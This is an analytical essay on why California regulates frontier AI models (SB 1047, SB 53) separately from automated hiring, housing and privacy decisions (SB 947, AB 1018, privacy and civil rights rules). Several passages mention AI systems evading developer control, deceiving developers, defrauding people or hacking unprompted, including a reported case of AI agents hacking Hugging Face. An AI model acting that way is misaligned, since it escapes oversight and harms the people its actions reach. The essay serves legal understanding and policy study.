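# California's separate laws for frontier AI and for automated decisions and privacy

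## The measures, the people and the competing explanations

California regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through two largely separate sets of measures. The first covers the few companies that train the largest AI models, and concerns disasters such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, or a system escaping its developer's control. The second covers the software that employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals use to judge people, and deals with discrimination, unfair dismissal and the handling of personal data. Different legislators wrote the main bills, different organisations campaigned for them, and mostly different agencies enforce the resulting rules.

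The two frontier measures are SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. The decision and privacy measures include the bills AB 2930, AB 1018, SB 7 and SB 947, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, and rules on automated hiring and firing under the state's civil rights law. (SB marks a bill that began in the Senate, and AB one that began in the Assembly, the lower house.) Of the four decision and privacy bills, only SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, has become law.

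California has many AI laws outside both sets. On the day Newsom signed SB 947, he also signed laws on clinical software, digital watermarks and deepfakes. A release from the Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes them all as a single "framework", though the statutes are much less connected than that term suggests.

### Models, decisions and who answers for them

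Frontier models are among the largest general-purpose AI models. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how they are later used. The newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the obvious examples.

An automated decision system (ADS) is defined by its use. The last text of AB 1018, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), describes a process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment about people. A tenant-screening program that gives each applicant a number is an ADS, even if it runs on a laptop. The definition doesn't cover spam filters or spreadsheets. The bill applied when an ADS contributed to a consequential decision, meaning one about work,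 housing, education, health care, credit, insurance or public benefits. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, gives the examples of a system that cuts off unemployment benefits a person is owed and one that marks down job applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

A company that builds a tenant-screening program is its developer, and a landlord who uses it to screen applicants is its deployer. An employer that builds its own hiring tool is both. AB 1018 put duties on developers and deployers. SB 53 uses "deploy" to mean a developer releasing a model to others, so a hospital that buys access to a frontier model is not a deployer and has no duties under that law. The privacy agency uses another term, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which has its own definition.

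These categories can overlap. If a recruiter pastes a hundred CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking, a frontier model is doing the work of an ADS. AB 1018's final text excluded generative AI systems unless they were intended or advertised for evaluating people in this way. Someone had to choose where to draw that line, so it makes sense to ask how the division came about.

### How a bill moves, and who moves it

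Every California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it, and many also have a sponsor. In Sacramento, "sponsor" usually means the outside group that developed the bill and campaigns for it, as the California State Senate's *Glossary of Terms* records. Elsewhere in the United States a sponsor is normally the legislator, and national groups use the word that way for California bills too. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), for example, names AB 1018's author as its sponsor. In the Californian sense, AB 1018 had two sponsors, a service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three different sponsors for that bill, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

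Once introduced, a bill goes to one or two policy committees that cover its subject, then to an appropriations committee if it would cost the state money, then to a vote of the whole house. The other house repeats the process. Sessions last two years and begin in odd-numbered years, so a bill that stalls in the first year can return in the second as a "two-year bill". A bill that is ready for a floor vote can also go onto the inactive file, a list of dormant measures, and come off it later.

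AB 1018 went through nearly all of this. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows that the Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June 2025 and two Senate committees approved it that summer. It went onto the inactive file on 13 September 2025 and came off on 21 August 2026. On 30 August it was one step from a final Senate vote, but the Senate never held that vote. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, lists it as dead.

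A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 947 passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, one Assembly vote short of the override threshold. In practice the governor's decision is final, because the Legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

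Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both frontier bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from San Ramon, has carried the general bill on automated decisions since 2023 under three successive bill numbers. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton and former member of Congress, wrote SB 7 and its successor, SB 947. Newsom, whose final term ends in January 2027, has acted on the four bills covered here that reached him, vetoing two. The California Privacy Protection Agency (the privacy agency), a regulator that voters created in 2020, can write binding rules without a new bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to a release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

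Legislators who worked on one subject also took an interest in the other, so a lack of interest does not explain any separation between the two. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in committee. Two months later, FastDemocracy's record shows, the bill went onto the inactive file at his request, probably because he was managing it on the Senate floor for Bauer-Kahan, who had announced the delay herself. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that Bauer-Kahan and McNerney each won passage in 2026 of a bill on voluntary outside review of AI. McNerney's bill concerns the risks of large models, which is a frontier AI issue.

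| Date | Measure | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov 2020 | Proposition 24 | Privacy | Voters approve it, creating the privacy agency |
| 1 Feb 2024 | AB 331 | Decisions | Dies in the Assembly a year after its introduction |
| 31 Aug 2024 | AB 2930 | Decisions | Dies in the Senate without a final vote |
| 29 Sep 2024 | SB 1047 | Frontier | Newsom vetoes it |
| 13 Sep 2025 | AB 1018 | Decisions | Goes onto the inactive file |
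| 23 Sep 2025 | Privacy agency's ADMT rules | Privacy | The state's rule-review office approves them |
| 29 Sep 2025 | SB 53 | Frontier | Newsom signs it |
| 1 Oct 2025 | Civil rights rules on automated employment decisions | Decisions | Take effect |
| 13 Oct 2025 | SB 7 | Decisions | Newsom vetoes it |
| 31 Aug 2026 | AB 1018 | Decisions | Dies as the session ends |
| 30 Sep 2026 | SB 947 | Decisions | Newsom signs it |

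Work on automated decisions started earlier than work on frontier AI. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 on 30 January 2023, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), about a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Among the decision and privacy measures before the last row of the table, every one that succeeded came from the voters or an agency and every bill failed, whereas the only frontier law came from the Legislature.

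### Whether the constitution required separate bills

California's constitution allows a statute only one subject, which its title must express. If biased hiring software and AI-assisted bioterrorism count as two subjects, this rule required lawmakers to write two bills, which is enough to explain why the laws are separate.

The courts have read the rule far too loosely for that. They ask whether a statute's parts are "reasonably germane" to a common theme, and they have struck down very few laws for failing the test. The best-known exception is *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), in which the state Supreme Court rejected a budget-related bill that changed many unrelated codes, with little to connect the changes beyond "fiscal affairs". An opponent of a combined AI bill could argue that "artificial intelligence" connects its parts just as weakly.

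The Legislature already treats artificial intelligence as a common subject, though. SB 53's official title, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), describes an act "relating to artificial intelligence", and AB 1018's title ends with the same words. SB 53 adds sections to three codes and combines safety disclosures with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. That combination is at least as varied as safety disclosures plus bias testing would have been, so the single-subject rule could not by itself have forced separate bills.

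A related rule requires amendments to be germane to the bill as introduced. It might have had some effect late in the process, since it makes it awkward to add hiring rules to a frontier AI bill in August. But each house judges germaneness for itself, and the Senate's glossary has an entry, "hijack", for amendments that replace a bill's contents with another subject. The division of work between committees doesn't explain much either, because the Assembly's privacy committee handled both SB 53 and AB 1018.

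### Design, coalition, inheritance

Lawmakers could have combined the subjects, then, and did not. There are three main candidates for why.

The design explanation is that lawmakers separated the subjects because the harms call for different rules. An auditor can check a lender's thousands of past decisions for bias, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. The regulated parties also differ, since frontier developers are a handful of rich companies, while deployers include a large share of the state's employers. If these differences drove the split, they should appear as reasons in first drafts, findings and hearings, before lobbying intensified. Both subjects should also be fully covered, since legislators who separated them to regulate each properly presumably wanted both regulated. AB 1018's failure fits poorly with this second prediction, because it leaves California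 with a statute on automated firing and discipline but no general one on automated decisions about housing or credit.

On the coalition explanation, the division between the laws results from who backed, fought and bargained over each bill. Bills should therefore shrink when strong opponents mobilise and pass when a constituency the governor needs insists on them. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that industry concerns helped stop AB 1018 in its first year. When the bill came back in August 2026, it had lost its impact assessments and third-party audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from OCBC, a business group that still opposed it. But the frontier bill, SB 53, also got weaker after lobbying by the tech industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law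 Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

That last fact limits what this kind of evidence can prove. If industry pressure trimmed both kinds of bill, it explains why each is as narrow as it is, but not why the two kinds are separate. Explaining the separation by coalitions requires more specific evidence, such as sponsors keeping a subject out of their bill to hold their support together, or opponents accepting one kind of rule only if the other was left out.

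The inheritance explanation attributes the split mainly to agencies and laws that predate the state's frontier AI bills. A privacy regulator can make rules about personal data, a civil rights agency about discrimination, and a labor commissioner about the workplace. When AI arrived in each of those fields, the existing body extended its rules to cover it. Catastrophic risk had no such body, so it needed its own law. If this explanation is right, the boundaries of the AI rules should match those of the older institutions. SB 947 fits, since its enforcers are the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors. SB 53 is harder to classify. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an old agency better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. That could be inheritance, or lawmakers may just have needed somewhere to put a new function.

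Older rules can also hold back new ones. According to JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)*, one of Newsom's objections to SB 7 was that it duplicated existing regulation. If he meant it, the older rules set the starting point and also gave him a reason to reject a new statute.

All three explanations can be true, and some mixture is likely. Older institutions could have separated the subjects, coalitions could then have decided how far legislation on each went, and lawmakers could have kept them separate because by then they saw good reasons to. The evidence can show which of these mattered most, and when.

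Explaining how the division arose doesn't settle whether it is defensible. The division might suit the harms each set of laws addresses even if it began as an accident of agency jurisdiction, and careful reasoning by lawmakers could still have left people unprotected.

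## What the frontier bills regulate

If lawmakers deliberately separated frontier AI from automated decisions, the wording of the frontier bills should show some sign of it. SB 1047 and SB 53 each define the harm they are meant to prevent, and most of the duties they place on developers depend on that definition, so few cover other harms. The main exception is SB 53's requirement that developers report certain incidents that kill or injure even one person.

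### Who the bills cover and what they require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. A company that retrained someone else's covered model also counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027. In June 2024, the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

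Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers also had to submit a signed statement of compliance to the state every year, undergo an annual outside audit from 2026, and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

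The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court and could have sought damages and court orders as well as penalties. If a violation hurt someone, damaged or took property, or put public safety at imminent risk, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a repeat. For a new model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million.

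SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, counts later fine-tuning towards it, and drops the cost test. It also requires the model to be general-purpose, which SB 1047 did not. SB 1047 might therefore have covered a very large model that could only score credit applications, but SB 53 can't.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue, including affiliates', above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or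 serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model unless the developer's own framework does. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. That evidence will be almost entirely about catastrophes. The law comes closest to addressing everyday decisions in the transparency report, which lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer might state there that customers may not use the model to screen tenants.

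Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law without risking that fine. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislatures, distinguishes SB 53 from other AI bills by its focus on developers rather than deployers.

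### Critical harm in SB 1047

One of the four clauses in SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. Financial damage alone could not satisfy this clause, however large. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so developers would have had to guess how many deaths it required.

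The infrastructure clause covered cyberattacks on systems whose failure would be debilitating for the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The attacks had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, with the damage from a series of attacks added together. The clause applied whether the model carried out the attacks itself or gave someone precise instructions for them.

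The autonomous-crime clause covered harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and had to be something that would be a Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The total harm again had to reach mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

This clause covered more ordinary harms than the others. If an AI agent had tricked 100,000 people out of $5,000 each, that would plausibly have been a critical harm, even though no single victim's loss was close to catastrophic. The losses would have totaled $500 million, theft by deception is a crime of intent, and the clause did not require the losses to come from one event.

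Biased hiring would not have qualified at any scale, because California treats job discrimination as a civil wrong under its civil rights statute, not as a Penal Code crime, and a rejected applicant loses an opportunity rather than property. Privacy is a closer case, because the Penal Code makes some eavesdropping a crime. But the eavesdropping would still have had to injure people or cause them to lose property, which most privacy violations don't do.

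The last clause, the only open-ended one, covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A creative lawyer might have argued that it applied to a model whose errors led hospitals to turn away thousands of patients. Applying it to discrimination in itself would have been much harder, because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Here those items were weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and autonomous crime.

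SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harm from other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's dangers, and harm that did not stem from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. These exclusions concern causation and would have applied in the same way to any kind of harm.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

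SB 53 replaces "mass casualties" with a number. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

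- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53 as enacted, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both a listed type of act and harm on the required scale. A model evading control, for example, counts only if it threatens harm on that scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the acts alongside the casualty and damage figures as if any one of them were enough. That would make the law far broader than it is, because any risk of a model evading control would be catastrophic, even if the model could do only trivial harm.

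SB 53 does not cover some harms that SB 1047 did. It drops the open-ended clause and cuts the list of crimes to four. A cyberattack no longer has to hit critical infrastructure, but the model now has to carry it out without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore excludes an attack by a human hacker who follows a frontier model's precise instructions, which SB 1047 explicitly covered. To qualify under SB 53, the agent that defrauds 100,000 people would have to steal more than twice as much, and a court would have to accept that 100,000 thefts were a "single incident", a term the law doesn't define.

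SB 53's exclusions are mostly similar to SB 1047's, and it also excludes lawful federal government activity and falls in share value. However, "property" includes intangible property, so the law might cover a few privacy harms. If a frontier model hacked an insurer unprompted and published millions of medical records, that would be a listed act and probably a single incident. The patients would have lost property only if the records were their property, and American courts disagree about whether they are.

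Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the loss of control of a model if either causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model's deception of its developer if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They will usually not have to report an escaped model that does a few million dollars of damage but injures nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took this view when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

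### Which limits keep out bias and privacy

The most visible limit in both bills is size. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53's threshold as a choice to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole. The bill's opening findings, where the Legislature gives its reasons, partly support this. The Legislature refers to harms from the most advanced systems and to the burden on smaller companies, but it also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Lawmakers therefore knew that the threshold was an imperfect proxy for danger.

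The size threshold does less to exclude bias than one might expect, though. It keeps out the small scoring programs that landlords and employers often buy. It doesn't keep out a recruiter who asks a frontier model to rank CVs. Some invented cases show how SB 53's limits apply:

| Invented case | Large enough model? | Single incident? | Listed act? | Enough injury or property loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
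| A small scoring program marks down older job applicants | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| A frontier model ranks a million CVs and marks down women | Yes | Unlikely | No | No |
| An insurer relies on a frontier model to refuse urgent care, and 60 patients suffer serious injury over a year | Yes | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| A frontier model hacks an insurer unsupervised and publishes millions of medical records | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
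| A frontier model steals $5,000 from each of 300,000 people unsupervised | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 would not cover hiring bias even without its size threshold and list of acts, because losing out on a job is neither an injury nor a loss of property. The list matters more for decisions that hurt people physically, such as the insurer's refusals of care. For leaks of personal data, the main obstacle is the restriction to injury and property loss. Only the single-incident requirement might exclude the mass theft, so it matters most for small harms that add up. SB 1047 had no single-incident requirement, but its autonomous-crime clause excluded bias because it required a crime and either injury or property loss.

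SB 53's whistleblower chapter is a check on this reading. It protects safety staff at frontier developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size but otherwise nearly matches the bill's main definition. The chapter still doesn't protect an employee who reports that a model is biased, although California's general whistleblower law may.

### Other laws and local rules

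Both bills made their duties additional to those under other law and preserved existing rights and remedies, including those under discrimination, employment and privacy laws. If an employer uses a frontier model to screen applicants and unlawfully rejects someone, that person can still bring a civil rights claim, and the model's developer still has its duties under SB 53.

SB 1047 had a small connection to those other laws. It required developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the bill's safety duties "or any other law", which would have included civil rights and privacy law. It also expressly preserved a section of the state's civil rights statute on agreements that stop employees from talking about harassment or discrimination. SB 53's internal channel covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of its transparency chapter.

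Both bills give way to federal law where it preempts them. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since 1 January 2025, but only those that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For example, SB 53 would block a Los Angeles ordinance on frontier safety frameworks but not one on biased hiring software.

That clause is the clearest sign in either text that the drafters thought of catastrophic risk as a distinct subject. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the override of local rules among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The clause could therefore reflect bargaining as easily as principle.

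### Findings and silence

SB 1047 opened with four findings and SB 53 with sixteen. SB 1047's findings list weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as dangers, and SB 53's list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. None of the twenty mentions discrimination, privacy or the effect of AI on jobs. The closest is a finding in SB 53 about protecting consumers, which is too general to tell us much.

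The appointments in the bills follow the same pattern. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity, and for industry, academia and the open-source community. The bill reserved none for civil rights or labour, though the Senate could have chosen such people for its two open seats. Both bills include unions and consumer advocates only on the body that plans CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

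Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. That is an accurate account of the law's coverage. The definitions are so detailed that omitting a problem is good evidence that the law does not cover it. Both bills require courts to interpret them liberally to serve their purposes, but a judge would struggle to find a purpose about discrimination in either.

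It's also unlikely that the drafters overlooked these subjects. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 listed bias, privacy violations and workforce displacement among the harms that frontier models had already caused. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, chaired that committee.

We can't tell from the bills' silence why they omit these subjects, because the design, coalition and inheritance explanations all predict it. Either bill's findings could easily have conveyed that bias needs different rules with one sentence about other legislation on discrimination, but neither bill has that sentence. I think this is only weak evidence against the design explanation, because legislatures write findings to justify what a bill does and rarely to explain what it omits.

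SB 1047 passed its final vote on 29 August 2024, two days before AB 2930 failed. Lawmakers last amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, eight days before AB 1018 moved to the inactive file. Both frontier texts were final while a bill on automated decisions was still pending, and their drafters may have left bias out because they expected the other bill to address it.

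## What the automated-decision and privacy rules regulate

The drafters of the frontier bills may have expected other legislation to deal with bias, but the obvious candidates, AB 2930 and AB 1018, both failed. California instead has privacy rules, civil rights rules and SB 947, which define automated systems differently, have different enforcers and leave different gaps. None of them exempts frontier models, so an employer who uses a frontier model to judge people can have duties under all three.

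### In law: the privacy agency's rules

Since 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, has required regulations that let people find out about businesses' use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and opt out of it, according to the summary of existing law in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The privacy agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025), but most of the ADMT duties start a year later.

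The rules apply to businesses covered by the privacy statute, which are for-profit companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. They do not cover government agencies, charities or most small landlords.

A tool counts as ADMT if it runs computations on people's personal information and a business lets the results replace, or "substantially replace", a human decision-maker. According to the National Law Review, a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments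 & Cybersecurity Audits*.

A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it doesn't count as involved, so the rules apply. If the manager reads each file and has the power to disagree, the tool isn't automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), even if its score determines the outcome in most cases.

The rules cover "significant decisions", which give or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Decisions about work include hiring, pay, promotion, task allocation and dismissal. Insurance and public benefits are not on the list. The privacy statute also exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold, because other privacy laws already govern it, so the rules affect lending and medicine less than they otherwise would.

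From 1 January 2027, a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must tell people beforehand why it is using the technology, how the technology works and what rights they have. Afterwards, anyone affected can ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the result.

People can also opt out, but with large exceptions. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) notes that the right is limited where a business provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer also needn't offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Those applicants still get a notice and, if they ask, an explanation.

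A business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must also conduct a risk assessment, weighing the benefits against the risks to the people concerned. The rules suggest that it consider unlawful discrimination among the possible harms. This duty began on 1 January 2026, and businesses must send the agency a summary and a signed attestation by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A company that supplies ADMT to another business for significant decisions must give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment.

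The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce these rules, with penalties of roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional. People can sue under the privacy statute over some data breaches, but not because a business failed to give them a notice or an explanation.

### In law: the civil rights rules

The Civil Rights Council writes regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the decades-old statute that is California's main law against job discrimination. It added rules on automated decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five employees and cover hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal and other terms of employment.

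These rules create few new duties and mostly explain how the existing ban on discrimination applies to software. An employer breaks the law if it uses an ADS that discriminates by race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic, even if no one intends it to. For example, if a tool screens out far more women than men, the employer has to show that the criterion the tool uses is job-related and necessary. An online game that scores reaction speed might screen out people with certain disabilities, so the employer may have to offer them another way to apply.

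Employers don't have to test their tools for bias, but if someone brings a claim, a court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. That gives a cautious employer a strong reason to test. Employers must also keep the data that go into and come out of these systems for four years, which makes a claim easier to prove.

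Under these rules, an applicant can sue for damages after filing a complaint with the Civil Rights Department, which can also investigate and sue on its own. No other measure in force on automated decisions offers a rejected applicant compensation. The rules do not give applicants a right to a notice, an explanation or an opt-out.

The rules can also apply to some software companies. They define an employer's "agent" to include a firm that screens applicants on the employer's behalf, including with an ADS. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the state Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees. A company that sells a complete screening service therefore faces some risk of liability. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose model probably doesn't, because its customer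 does the screening.

### In law: SB 947

SB 947, which becomes operative on 1 July 2027, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) when disciplining or firing an employee. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other American state has such a ban. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers employers of any size, including state and local government, and places no duties on the developers of the software they use.

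An employer may rely "primarily" on an ADS if a human corroborates the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. When announcing the decision, the employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on an ADS and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

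The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", and it allows fairly weak corroboration. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer for slow work. The manager may corroborate the recommendation with witness interviews or personnel files, but may also use the data that produced it. If the packer's scanner was faulty, a manager who checks only the scanner's logs will probably confirm the mistake.

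Once someone shows that an employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system. Without this rule, an employee would have to find out how much weight a manager gave to a score, which only the employer knows.

The labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Nothing in the statute gives workers the right to sue, and *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that they can't. GovBuddy's summary incorrectly says that they can. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The main protections cover only employees, which probably excludes most app-based drivers,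 because California classes them as independent contractors.

SB 947 is stricter than the privacy rules on firing and discipline. The privacy rules allow an employer to fire someone by software alone if it gives the required notices and rights, whereas SB 947 prohibits this. If a reviewer really checks each case and can change the result, the software falls outside the privacy agency's definition of ADMT, so an employer who follows SB 947 conscientiously may have no ADMT duties for dismissals. If the reviewer is less careful or has less authority, both sets of rules could apply. SB 947 expressly preserves the privacy agency's rules, but it excuses employers from most other state notice requirements that are substantially similar to its own.

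### Failed: AB 2930 and AB 1018

AB 2930 would have required developers and deployers to assess their tools for discrimination, and deployers to tell people when a tool was helping to make a decision about them. People could have asked for another process, if one was feasible, when a decision was based entirely on the tool. The bill's last version, from August 2024, covered only employment. State officials would have enforced it.

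AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's next attempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the bill as broadly similar to its predecessors, with independent audits as the main addition. The bill's last text, dated 28 August 2026, no longer included the audits or the developers' own assessments. The remaining provisions were mostly a right to information and a right to challenge a decision.

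Developers would have had to give deployers instructions for each approved use, an account of whether and how they could retrain the system, and any technical information they needed to comply. The text reproduced by CalMatters put most of the work on deployers, both public and private:

- Before finalising a decision, a deployer had to give notice that it was using an ADS and explain how to find out what kinds of personal characteristics the system assessed. A general notice on a website was enough.
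- If the decision went against someone, the deployer had 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. On request, it also had to identify the data used and any factors that had disproportionately affected the result.
- A deployer with more than 25 employees had to let the person correct wrong information and appeal. If the original decision turned out to be incorrect, the deployer had to put it right.

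AB 1018 differed most from current law on appeals. Under the privacy agency's rules, a business can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, whereas AB 1018 would have required an appeal. The bill would also have covered decisions about insurance and government benefits.

The rules would have made exceptions for health care and lending, though. Hospitals, health insurers and others covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA would have had to give advance notice, but would have owed patients explanations and appeals only for decisions about financial assistance. If a health insurer used software to refuse someone treatment, that person would probably have gained only the advance notice. Staff and job applicants at these organizations would have kept the full set of rights. Lenders could have relied on the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those contained the same information.

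A deployer would also have taken on a developer's responsibilities if it used a system on more than 6,000 people in three years without any documentation from the developer, or for a purpose the developer hadn't approved. Earlier drafts would have required such a deployer to assess the system for bias, but the last text would have required little more than keeping records, unless the deployer passed the system on to others.

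Only the attorney general could have enforced the last version, which set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, fifty times the penalty in SB 947. Until 2030, the attorney general would usually have had to give a company 60 days to fix a problem first, unless the company had knowingly broken the law or had already received a notice.

### What counts as an automated system

The differences between the four surviving definitions, three in law and one in AB 1018's last text, determine whether a person has any rights. The definitions differ most in how they treat tools that advise a human without replacing them.

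| Measure | Status | Covers a tool that only advises a human? | Must produce a score or similarly simple output? | Covers a general-purpose chatbot used to judge people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy agency's rules | In law | No, if the human is properly involved | No | Yes |
| Civil rights rules | In law | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 947 | In law, from July 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its output is simple enough |
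| AB 1018 | Failed | Yes | Yes | Only if intended or advertised for that purpose |

In its *Floor Alert* (2026), CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, urged a vote against AB 1018 and listed as industry's "#1 concern" that the bill should cover only high-risk tools that replace humans, not those that advise them. This limit is close to the definition the privacy agency had already adopted. It would exclude a tenant-screening score that a landlord considers properly but nearly always follows, even though the score might affect the applicant as much as an automatic rejection.

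The requirement for a simple output matters more for newer AI. SB 947 and AB 1018 both describe a process that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A chatbot that ranks ten employees clearly does this, but one that writes a two-page account of an employee's year, with no rating or advice, arguably does not, even if a manager fires the employee because of it. The civil rights rules avoid this problem by covering any computational process that makes or facilitates a decision about an employment benefit.

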